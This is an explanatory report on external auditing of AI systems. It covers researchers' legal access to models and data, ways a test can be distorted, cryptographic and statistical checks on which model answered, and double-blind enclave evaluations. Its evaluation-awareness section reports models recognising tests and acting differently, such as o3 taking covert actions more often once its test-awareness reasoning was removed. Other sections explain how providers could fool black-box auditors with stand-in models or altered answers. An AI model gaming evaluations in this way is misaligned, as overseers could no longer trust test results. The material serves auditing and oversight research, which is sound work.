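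The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of decisions on exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of 7 December 2026 for evidence in favour of new exemptions and 22 February 2027 for opposing evidence. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for good-faith security research should survive. But even a new exemption for AI research would not stop developers from closing researchers' accounts.

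### Reporting a flaw in 2026

Developers now invite outsiders to report some kinds of flaw. OpenAI, for example, encourages "responsible vulnerability research and disclosure" and pays for reports through a bug bounty programme. These programmes grew out of computer security, which creates a difficulty for researchers who find bias or bad advice.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Anthropic's and Google's bug-report forms cover vulnerabilities, as does one of OpenAI's two forms. OpenAI's other form covers harmful content, and Google sends complaints about content to other channels. Only three of the twelve let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but often had no field for the model version, which a developer needs to know to fix the flaw.

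Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' chatbots usually has to fill in a separate form for each company. There is little evidence that developers share these reports with competitors or make them public, so a researcher who reports a flaw without publishing it has told only the company that already controls the information. FLARE-AI is meant to fix this with a single form, which has six required questions and can send the answers to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. It doesn't yet produce reports in the format that regulators such as the AI Office require.

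A shared form saves time but doesn't protect the person who fills it in, and its designers still call safe harbours "essential". In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research, intended to give testers clear authorisation and legal protection. Adoption is voluntary, so a developer that doesn't want to hear from researchers can decline, just as it can decline to invite METR.

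### Researchers' right to data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, gives researchers a right to data that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, but it was written for social media, online marketplaces and search engines. It applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Researchers can get data by two routes. Both allow them to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and the second also allows them to study the platform's measures against those risks. They may not use the data for any other purpose.

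The simpler route covers data already visible on the platform, such as public posts and their like counts. Researchers apply to the platform itself and do not have to belong to a university, so a nonprofit group can qualify. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need.

The second route covers data that the public can't see. It became usable on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050, took effect. It works as follows:

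1. The researcher applies to the *Digital Services Coordinator*, the national regulator, of the country where the platform has its EU base. For Meta, TikTok, X and Google this is Ireland. The researcher can also apply through the coordinator at home, which makes a first assessment and forwards it.
2. The application must show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, meets the conditions on independence, funding and security, needs the data for the stated project, and will publish the results free of charge.
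3. The coordinator in the platform's home country decides, normally within 80 working days. If it approves, the researcher becomes a *vetted researcher* for that project only, and the coordinator sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so on only two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researcher's need.
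5. The coordinator rules on that within a further 15 days.

Under the rules, researchers may request, for example, records of what individual users saw, data behind recommendations and targeted advertising, content moderation records, and results of the platform's tests of new features. These test results are close to what an AI auditor wants, because they let an outsider compare a company's internal findings with its public statements.

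Unlike OpenAI or Anthropic when METR tests their models, the platform doesn't choose the researcher, can't reject a project because it dislikes the question, and has to persuade a regulator before it withholds anything. But the procedure is slow. A researcher who applied on the first day could have waited until about the end of February 2026 for a decision, and longer if the platform objected. That delay is tolerable for a multi-year study of teenagers' feeds, but AI developers often replace a model within months.

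Enforcement so far has mainly concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. On 5 December 2025 it issued its first final decision under the Act, fining X for three breaches, one of which was its treatment of researchers. X's terms of service forbade eligible researchers to collect public data independently, including by *scraping* (automatically copying it from web pages). The Commission also found that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. It gave X 90 working days to submit a plan to fix these problems.

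That decision matters to uninvited testers mainly because it found that the company's terms of service, which forbade the research, were part of its breach of Article 40. In the United States, by contrast, a company's terms can make research a breach of contract. But the Commission took almost two years from opening the case to reach its decision, which was too late for studies that researchers had planned in the meantime, such as a study of a particular election.

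### What a similar right over AI models would need

The AI Act contains nothing comparable. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, point out that it gives researchers and civil society no access to data or models, although the EU had just given vetted researchers access to platforms through the Digital Services Act. The two laws probably differ because the AI Act follows the model of product safety law, in which the manufacturer shows officials or a designated assessor that its product complies, and academics are not expected to inspect it. The Digital Services Act deals with risks that arise from how millions of people use a service, and its drafters had seen platforms shut researchers out.

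Some chatbots come under the Digital Services Act. Grok is built into X, so X's duties as a very large platform extend to it, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed it. A chatbot that searches the web may also count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. However, Article 40 applies only once the Commission designates a service. Researchers would then gain a right to data about the service and its risks, but the article doesn't mention running new tests on the underlying model or access to its weights.

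That is the main reason lawmakers could not simply copy Article 40 into the AI Act. A platform already has the data it must hand over, but evidence about a model often doesn't exist until somebody runs the test. A request would therefore have to specify the version, the number of queries, whether the safety filters are on, and who pays for the computing. The developer would also have to keep that version running until the study ended. The AI Office could decide on requests about general-purpose models, and national authorities could decide on those about high-risk systems such as the ranking tool. Both would need staff who could judge whether a proposed experiment was sound and safe.

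Hartmann and colleagues want the AI Act to provide access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They also want non-governmental organisations and investigative journalists to have access to platform data, because these groups have uncovered many of the problems that led to regulation. Wider eligibility would make it harder for a company to discourage criticism by building close ties with a few universities, but regulators would have to vet more applicants, and data could leak from more places.

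A more modest right, modelled on the public-data route, would let anyone studying risks in good faith test a product that is already open to the public, with automated queries if necessary. The developer could not use its terms to stop them. This would turn the voluntary safe harbour into law, and researchers would need no vetting for most subjects. It would do little for someone rejected by the ranking tool, because the public can't use that tool. To test it, a researcher would need the slower route, with an authority that could order the software firm to provide a login.

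## How a test can give a false picture

Even if an authority ordered the software firm to give a researcher a login to the ranking tool, the firm could connect that login to a version that treats older applicants better than the one employers use. The researcher would then run a sound experiment, find no problem and publish a false conclusion.

The firm in this case has distorted the test rather than restricted it. Restricting a test means giving the tester too few queries, too little time or no access to the model's internals. Testers usually know about restrictions and can report them, as METR did when it listed what its agreement with OpenAI left out. They often can't report a distortion because the results look normal. Distortion mainly arises when the tested version differs from the one people use, the developer publishes only favourable results, or the model behaves differently when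 it detects a test.

### When the tested version differs from the one people use

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully in the laboratory but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators missed this for years because they relied on laboratory tests that followed a published procedure.

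In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the instruments were working. After the results came out in spring 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

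The language model that customers use can differ from the one that was tested simply because the company hosting it wanted to save money. Storing a model's weights less precisely makes it cheaper to run but can change its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The answers from 11 of them differed detectably from those produced by the weights Meta had published, so the results of a safety test on Meta's weights might not hold for those services. The differences don't show that any of the 11 meant to deceive its customers, since a wrongly set option could have the same effect.

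A company can also clean up only the part of its product that a tester will see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching for scam adverts in Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found. This removed some real scams but also made the problem look smaller to the regulators than it was.

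### Publishing only the best result

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes give each model a score, which developers use in their publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions there privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

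The scores depend partly on luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

Reporting only the highest of several test scores exaggerates a model's quality, even if every score is genuine. Suppose a firm's tool for ranking CVs agrees with recruiters on 80% of applicants, and the firm measures this on 20 separate samples of 200 CVs. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 85% on average. If the firm publishes only that score, it has reported a real test result that is about five percentage points too high.

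Private testing has a legitimate use, because developers need to compare candidate versions before choosing one. Singh and colleagues would still allow it, but want the Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions. Most of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They also give inconsistent estimates, based on simulations, of how much private testing raises a score (about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, about 50 points from 20 in another), so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

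An outsider can't discover the other 19 samples by testing the finished tool. To find them, an auditor needs either the firm's internal results or a rule requiring the firm to register each test before running it and report the outcome.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can distort a test without any help from its developer. A model with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, may behave better under test or deliberately underperform. The table combines measurements made or collected for *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) with results from an experiment on OpenAI's o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI.

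| Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Runs of a scheming test in which its reasoning mentioned evaluation | Up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | How often it expressed awareness of a test, as training progressed | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| o3 | Rate of covert actions after researchers removed its reasoning about being tested | Rose from 13.2% to 24.2% |
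| o3 | Rate of covert actions after researchers inserted such reasoning | Fell from 24.5% to 18.6% |
| Twelve models | Ability to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 |

The o3 results are the most worrying because they show that the model's belief about whether it was being tested changed its behaviour. The other rows cover only whether a model recognises a test, and a model that does may still behave as it would elsewhere.

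For the last row, Li and colleagues showed the models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Within each family of closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. Because the researchers asked outright, the scores are probably an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, assuming they answered honestly. The study doesn't cover models these companies released later in 2026.

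Counting how often a model mentions being tested underestimates how often it is aware of the test, as Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview showed. Anthropic later used a tool that translates activations into words. Apollo Research reports that the tool found signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned being tested.

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real conversations, for instance by removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. But Li and colleagues found that the original model's style affected the results even after they had replaced several messages. Developers can also suppress the activations linked to recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

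Li and colleagues recommend publishing test results with a measure of how easily the model can recognise the test. A regulator could then give less weight to good behaviour in tests that are easy to recognise.

### Which distortions need intent

The purpose of Volkswagen's software was to pass emissions tests, so the company could not plausibly call the false results an accident. An AI developer may have an innocent explanation for a mismatch between the tested system and the released one, such as an update that went live the day after the test. Someone has to decide to publish one result out of twenty, but that person may have thought they were simply describing the best version. Evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested, can occur without any intent from the developer.

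Intent matters because the law may excuse an honest mistake. California's SB 53 has a good-faith exemption, so proving that two versions differ would not establish a violation if the developer had reasonably believed they were the same. The EU's fines for misleading information about general-purpose models cover negligence as well as intent, so the Commission wouldn't have to prove intent to deceive.

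Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes it harder to judge whether a developer's claims are misleading. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests in testing. That statement can be true even if the model refuses far fewer in ordinary use. Whether it is misleading depends largely on whether the developer knew that the model recognised the test but did not disclose it. The evidence would be in internal test results, emails and the model's reasoning, which a black-box tester rarely sees.

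*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes that auditors reach separate verdicts on whether the system meets the standard and on whether the audit interface matches the real product. A mismatch could then trigger an investigation before anyone has proved intent. Lawmakers could go further and make it an offence to supply a different version for testing without disclosing the difference, whatever the reason.

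### What a black-box tester cannot detect

Suppose the law requires the software firm to set up an interface for auditors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only the answers from that interface can't detect manipulation that makes those answers meet the required standard. The firm could connect the interface to a stand-in model that meets the standard, and the answers would look just like those of an honest firm. The auditor could send more queries, but they would only give a more precise measurement of the stand-in.

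*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that a company can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy if its model has a large capacity, meaning it can fit very complicated patterns. This holds even if the regulator knows what type of model it is. The paper concludes that regulators need more than black-box access.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the company knows the auditor's queries and what the auditor is measuring, which is realistic for a declared audit. A few false answers can then make a system look fairer than it is. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 200 older and 200 younger applicants, changing only two answers would hide one percentage point of unfairness.

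Auditors can respond by including *canaries*, which are queries whose true answers they already know, perhaps because they obtained them through an ordinary account. The chance of catching at least one false answer is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here n is the number of queries, m is the number of answers the company changed, k is the number of canaries, and q is the probability that a canary looks like any other query. With 400 queries and 50 canaries that always look like other queries (q = 1), the auditor has a 22% chance of catching a company that changed two answers and a 92% chance of catching one that changed twenty.

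Godinot and colleagues therefore want to make cheating companies change more answers. In their method, the company must first answer a much larger set of queries. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers through an encrypted protocol that hides which ones it reads. To pass by cheating, a company has to falsify answers throughout the larger set, which makes it more likely to hit a canary.

Evaluators can also hide the test questions from the developer. A newsletter by MINT Research describes how AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way in August 2026. The model answered the questions inside a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs agreed code on data the hardware's owner can't read. Google never saw the questions, so it could not prepare the model for them. However, the evaluators could not inspect all of the code, and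 Google's services helped verify that the enclave was running the agreed code. Hiding the questions also doesn't prove that the tested model is the one customers use.

### Comparing undercover queries with declared ones

The equivalent of driving the car on the road is to send queries through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with those from the declared test. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of declared queries, and the tester suspects that the rate in ordinary use is 5%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of queries the tester needs on each side is:

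n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. For 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, it is 1.96. The value of z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, called the *power*. For 80% power it is 0.84. The calculation is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03² ≈ 585

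With 585 queries on each side, the tester would expect about 12 failures in the declared test and 29 in ordinary use. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 2% versus 3%, would require about 3,800 queries on each side, and somebody has to judge every answer.

Both sides of the comparison need the same mix of questions, or the questions themselves could explain any difference in the results. The undercover accounts must also look ordinary. An account that sends 585 medical questions in an hour doesn't look like a worried patient's, and the developer may ban it. EU officials testing a general-purpose model can have the provider's logging switched off, which makes their questions harder to track.

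Undercover accounts are less practical for the ranking tool, since only employers can buy it. But an auditor could compare the declared interface with decisions that employers have already received. An employer's records may not state applicants' sex, for example, so the auditor would have to guess it from first names. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this on a standard dataset, with guesses that were 94.2% accurate. Using 750 queries, 127 of them for cross-checking, they detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must measure the accuracy of the guesses independently, because a company that supplied the figure could overstate the expected errors and hide its manipulation among them.

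### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

A tester can also check, more generally, whether two interfaces run the same model. Gao and colleagues collect several answers to each prompt from both interfaces and compare them position by position. If answers from different interfaces resemble each other less than answers from the same interface do, the models probably differ. With about 10 answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as lower precision or further training. Each of their commercial audits cost less than a dollar.

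*DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It then uses the probabilities the copy assigns to check whether the service's answers fall where they should among the trusted ones. *KBF* (2026) reports a test that identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 comparisons, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, which would be too high for an accusation of fraud based on the test alone.

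These tests need a trustworthy reference for comparison. For an open model, testers can use the published weights. For a closed one, they could save the answers from the official test and compare them with later answers from the public product, but an honest developer that had updated its model would also fail. A dishonest developer could recognise unusual queries and send only those to the right model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats resistance to such evasion as a basic requirement. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a provider might mix answers from two models, which makes the substitution harder to detect statistically. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the developer swapped individual answers, and an auditor who saw only labels could not detect the swaps.

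### Cryptographic proof of which model answered

In November 2026, Anthropic published a way for a provider to prove which model wrote an answer without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the prototype, FlashProve, which works in three steps:

1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, a kind of cryptographic seal that ties it to those weights.
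2. When the model answers a query, the provider can generate a proof that the committed weights produced the answer.
3. The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

An evaluator could record the commitment in its report. Customers could then check whether the model answering them was the one the evaluator tested.

The main obstacle is the computing power needed to produce proofs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, took about 72 times as much GPU capacity as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof is much easier, taking about 17 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens. A regulator might therefore ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers, without the provider being able to predict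 which ones. Proving one in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 9% to the computing required.

The proof also depends on the software being correct. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant to verify the protocol's main properties, but does not guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs less computation. It takes a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, which can reveal unauthorised changes to the model. The checker needs a copy of the weights to recompute the fingerprint, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

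*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says participants at a workshop on verification thought that proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers also have a reason to want this proof, because it could expose tampering by an insider. But it doesn't address evaluation awareness, since the same weights can behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

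### Checking the logs

Logs are an easier source of evidence about which version answered. A tester can record the time and text of every query and ask the provider for the matching log entries, including the model version and any special routing. The tester then compares these with entries for ordinary customers at the same time. If the test queries and the customers' queries went to different versions, the logs show this without a statistical test.

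Logs can also help establish intent. An instruction to send one tester's account to a separate version is harder to explain as an accident than a difference in failure rates is. But the provider keeps the logs and could alter them, so an investigator should compare them with records that somebody else holds, such as answers customers saved or bills from a cloud company.

A provider may refuse to hand over logs of ordinary use because they can contain customers' medical questions, business plans and, for the ranking tool, CVs.

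## Trade secrets, security and privacy as grounds for refusing access

A provider may withhold its logs to protect the people whose CVs or medical questions they contain. Developers also have reasons of their own for keeping testers out. A tester might let the model's weights be stolen, or might learn commercial secrets or dangerous information, such as how to make a pathogen. All four risks are real, but most of them justify choosing testers carefully or leaving some details out of the published report, rather than refusing access altogether.

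### What a developer stands to lose

Privacy is a reason to control how an auditor uses personal data, but seldom a reason to refuse the audit. If a firm's software ranks job applicants, EU data protection law restricts what the firm may do with their CVs, and the applicants did not submit them for an auditor to read. However, an auditor checking whether the software disadvantages older applicants needs ages and scores, not names. The firm can remove the names, although a full work history may still identify somebody. It can also run the auditor's program on its own computers and release only the totals. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions MedPerf, a platform that evaluates medical AI on private data without moving the data out of the institution that holds it. Under this arrangement, the auditor has to trust the institution to use complete records.

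Theft of the weights would do more lasting damage. A thief with a copy can run the model for free and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) warns that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft, tampering and data leaks. A small nonprofit is also probably easier to break into than a large laboratory. The risk of theft is a good reason not to send testers the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse white-box testing on the developer's own machines, and hardly any reason to refuse black-box testing.

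Dangerous information is different because a tester has to read a model's answer to find out whether the model can explain how to culture a pathogen. The developer can insist on a tester with the right training and security, and the tester can leave the instructions out of the report and state that they would have worked. The tester's answer key may also contain dangerous instructions. *Hashmarks* proposes a benchmark that hides the correct answers by publishing only a scrambled fingerprint, or *hash*, of each one. A model's answer counts as correct if it produces the same hash. This suits questions with one short, exact answer, but it doesn't hide the questions from the developer.

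Developers' strongest argument for refusing access is the need to protect commercial secrets. A laboratory may spend a fortune discovering which training methods fail, and a rival that obtained those findings could avoid the expense. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) points out that the law protects trade secrets as property, and that too much transparency could hurt small companies more than large ones. It adds that source code often does little to explain an AI system's decisions. A ranking tool's code, for example, might look the same whether the tool was fair or not, because most of what it has learned is in the weights. However, the paper accepts that authorities will need the code in high-stakes cases such as an accident investigation.

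*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that nobody can know whether code qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, but disclosing the code could destroy its secrecy. Most companies simply assert that their code qualifies. In one American case, the supposedly proprietary code of a breathalyser turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms that arguably did not. Somebody outside the company therefore has to examine the code. Commercial secrecy justifies limiting access to people who are bound to keep the secret, and refusing those people only when they could answer their question without it.

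### Article 78 and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else who applies the Act to keep confidential the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their task.

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that the Act favours companies in disputes over secrecy. The authority has to justify its request, while the company can claim secrecy with little evidence, and the Act sets no procedure or deadline for settling the dispute. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to substantiate a claim. If they failed, the authority could examine the material in a secure facility.

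He overstates how much Article 78 helps a company that wants to refuse access. The article mainly governs what authorities request and how they protect it, and gives providers no general right to withhold information. His description of what happens "in practice" is also largely a prediction, since the high-risk duties do not yet apply. But he is right that a procedure is missing. Without limits like the 15-day ones that the Digital Services Act sets for objections and rulings, a provider that disputes a request could delay an investigation for a long time.

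EU trade-secret law, Directive (EU) 2016/943, is less of an obstacle than companies sometimes imply. It protects information only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It doesn't override laws that require companies to disclose information to public authorities. It also allows people to discover a secret by testing a product on public sale, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A chatbot's terms of service might try to create such a duty. In lawsuits, judges can limit who sees confidential documents. Gauci points to the "confidentiality rings" used by courts in competition cases, which allow only named people to read the evidence.

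The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025 that a company can't use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse to explain an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, it relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, however complex the algorithm.

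Gauci finds a presumption in favour of transparency in the ruling, which seems too strong because the Court required a case-by-case balance. The ruling also concerns a person's right to understand a decision about themselves. If the employer had left the decision to the ranking tool, a rejected applicant might use the ruling to learn how the tool had treated their CV, but it would not entitle them to the error rate for applicants over fifty. Auditors would benefit most from the ruling's procedure, in which an independent body sees the material before deciding whether secrecy justifies withholding it.

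### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some limits on access come from treaties, which the EU can't change by amending the AI Act. In a *source-code clause*, governments promise not to make each other's companies hand over source code as a condition of selling their software. Jones, Collins and colleagues explain in *Written evidence* to a House of Lords committee that the clauses were a response to governments that acquired technology by demanding it from foreign companies. But the governments that do this have not signed treaties containing the clauses.

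The EU's agreement with Singapore contains a clause on source code. The agreement took effect on 1 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026). In the version published before legal revision, the European Union and Singapore's *Agreement on digital trade* (2024), the clause does not affect the right of regulators, courts, police or conformity assessment bodies to demand source code for an investigation or inspection, before or after the product goes on sale, provided they guard against leaks. A private assessor qualifies if it exercises powers delegated by a government. A market surveillance authority could therefore still inspect the code of a Singaporean ranking tool. The clause does not list academics or journalists, so a law that made giving them access to source code a condition of sale might breach the agreement.

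The clause protects only software owned by a person or company of the other party, so an American laboratory could not simply rely on the Singapore agreement. Jones and colleagues add that companies normally can't invoke such clauses themselves. A government would have to take up their case.

What the clauses cover is less clear. Jones and colleagues note that the treaties don't define "source code" and that computer scientists have no settled definition either. A broad reading might include algorithms, training data and even the programming interface through which outsiders query a system. The clauses could then obstruct black-box audits, so Jones and colleagues want any future clause to exclude interfaces explicitly.

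In *Digital Trade Agreements*, a paper for the digital rights network EDRi, Domínguez de Olazábal (2025) doubts that the exceptions will protect regulators. She cites a review that found governments had succeeded in only 2 of 48 attempts to use the general exceptions in world trade law. Those exceptions often require a government to prove that it chose the least trade-restrictive measure available. The Singapore agreement's exception for authorities doesn't contain that test, so the record is weak evidence about whether that exception will protect them. The record is more worrying for academics and journalists, whose access would depend on the general exceptions.

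There is also evidence that trade policy affected the AI Act. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, presented a study to EU officials in January 2021, before the Commission proposed the Act. According to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021), she warned that the EU's negotiating position could limit future AI rules. She later obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* (Bertuzzi, 2023), a report for the news site Euractiv, says the documents show that the trade department made several requests to the department drafting the Act. It attributes restrictions on public authorities' and external auditors' access to source code to a digital trade agreement.

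The final Act lets national authorities see the source code of high-risk systems, but only in what Rawal and colleagues describe as limited circumstances. The documents suggest that EU officials used a trade commitment to argue for a weaker domestic rule. They don't prove that trade policy was the only reason for the limits, since companies such as Google were lobbying against source-code access at the same time.

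The public could not follow that argument while lawmakers were negotiating the Act. In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation requested the trade department's documents on it. The Commission identified 14, released three in full and withheld two entirely because it thought disclosure could weaken the EU's position in trade talks. It released more in September 2024, after the Act became law, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*.

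Governments now disagree about trade clauses that restrict access to source code. Jones and colleagues report that the United States withdrew its support for them in October 2023 and that New Zealand stopped negotiating them, while the EU and the UK continued. The EU's agreement with India also restricts access to source code. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* criticises the agreement for omitting the algorithmic accountability language found in a UK text and for not requiring companies to preserve logs. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked EU lawmakers to remove source-code access provisions wherever they "add burden without improving safety".

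### Constitutional objections in the United States

American developers can challenge a disclosure law under the Constitution. The main test so far concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its property without compensation, and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

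The property argument draws on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property and that the government might owe compensation for revealing a secret it had promised to keep. But the Court also held that a company had no such claim over data it submitted for a pesticide licence knowing that the agency could disclose them. California could argue by analogy that a developer who chooses to sell there accepts the state's conditions, although a duty to publish secrets directly differs somewhat from submitting them to an agency that may disclose them.

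In compelled speech cases, American courts are usually more tolerant of laws that make companies state plain facts about their products than of laws that make them express opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech. SB 53 requires a framework explaining how a developer approaches catastrophic risk. This involves more judgement than a list of datasets, which looks more like fact, and may be easier to challenge.

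In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case went ahead, finding that the company had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling was preliminary and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. Both of xAI's arguments are mainly about publication. They would be weaker against a law that gave a regulator confidential access, because the company's trade secrets would stay confidential and it would not have to address the public.

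### Why testers keep secrets too

A developer that can read a tester's questions can prepare the model for them. This can also happen by accident, if questions sent through the developer's interface end up in later training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study as strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. They also cite research from 2026 in which leaked questions raised scores, more so in larger models. A model could then pass a published safety test because it had memorised the answers.

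To keep their prompts confidential, testers have mostly relied on contracts and on *zero-logging*, a developer's promise not to store their queries. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write on behalf of Google that these measures "have long kept external test prompts confidential". A tester has no easy way to confirm this. Alternatively, the developer could give the tester the model's weights to run privately. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has received a leading model's unencrypted weights for this purpose.

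### How the double-blind evaluation worked

In its August 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, AVERI aimed to keep both Google's weights and the test questions secret. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. No model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate evaluation with its own questions.

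Both used a secure enclave. Its chip encrypts everything in memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. It also produces an *attestation*, a signed fingerprint of the software inside. If anyone changes the software, the fingerprint changes too. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers the questions and grading code.
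2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks that the enclave is running the expected software.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Both upload their secret material and code. They may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
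6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it, and sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them.

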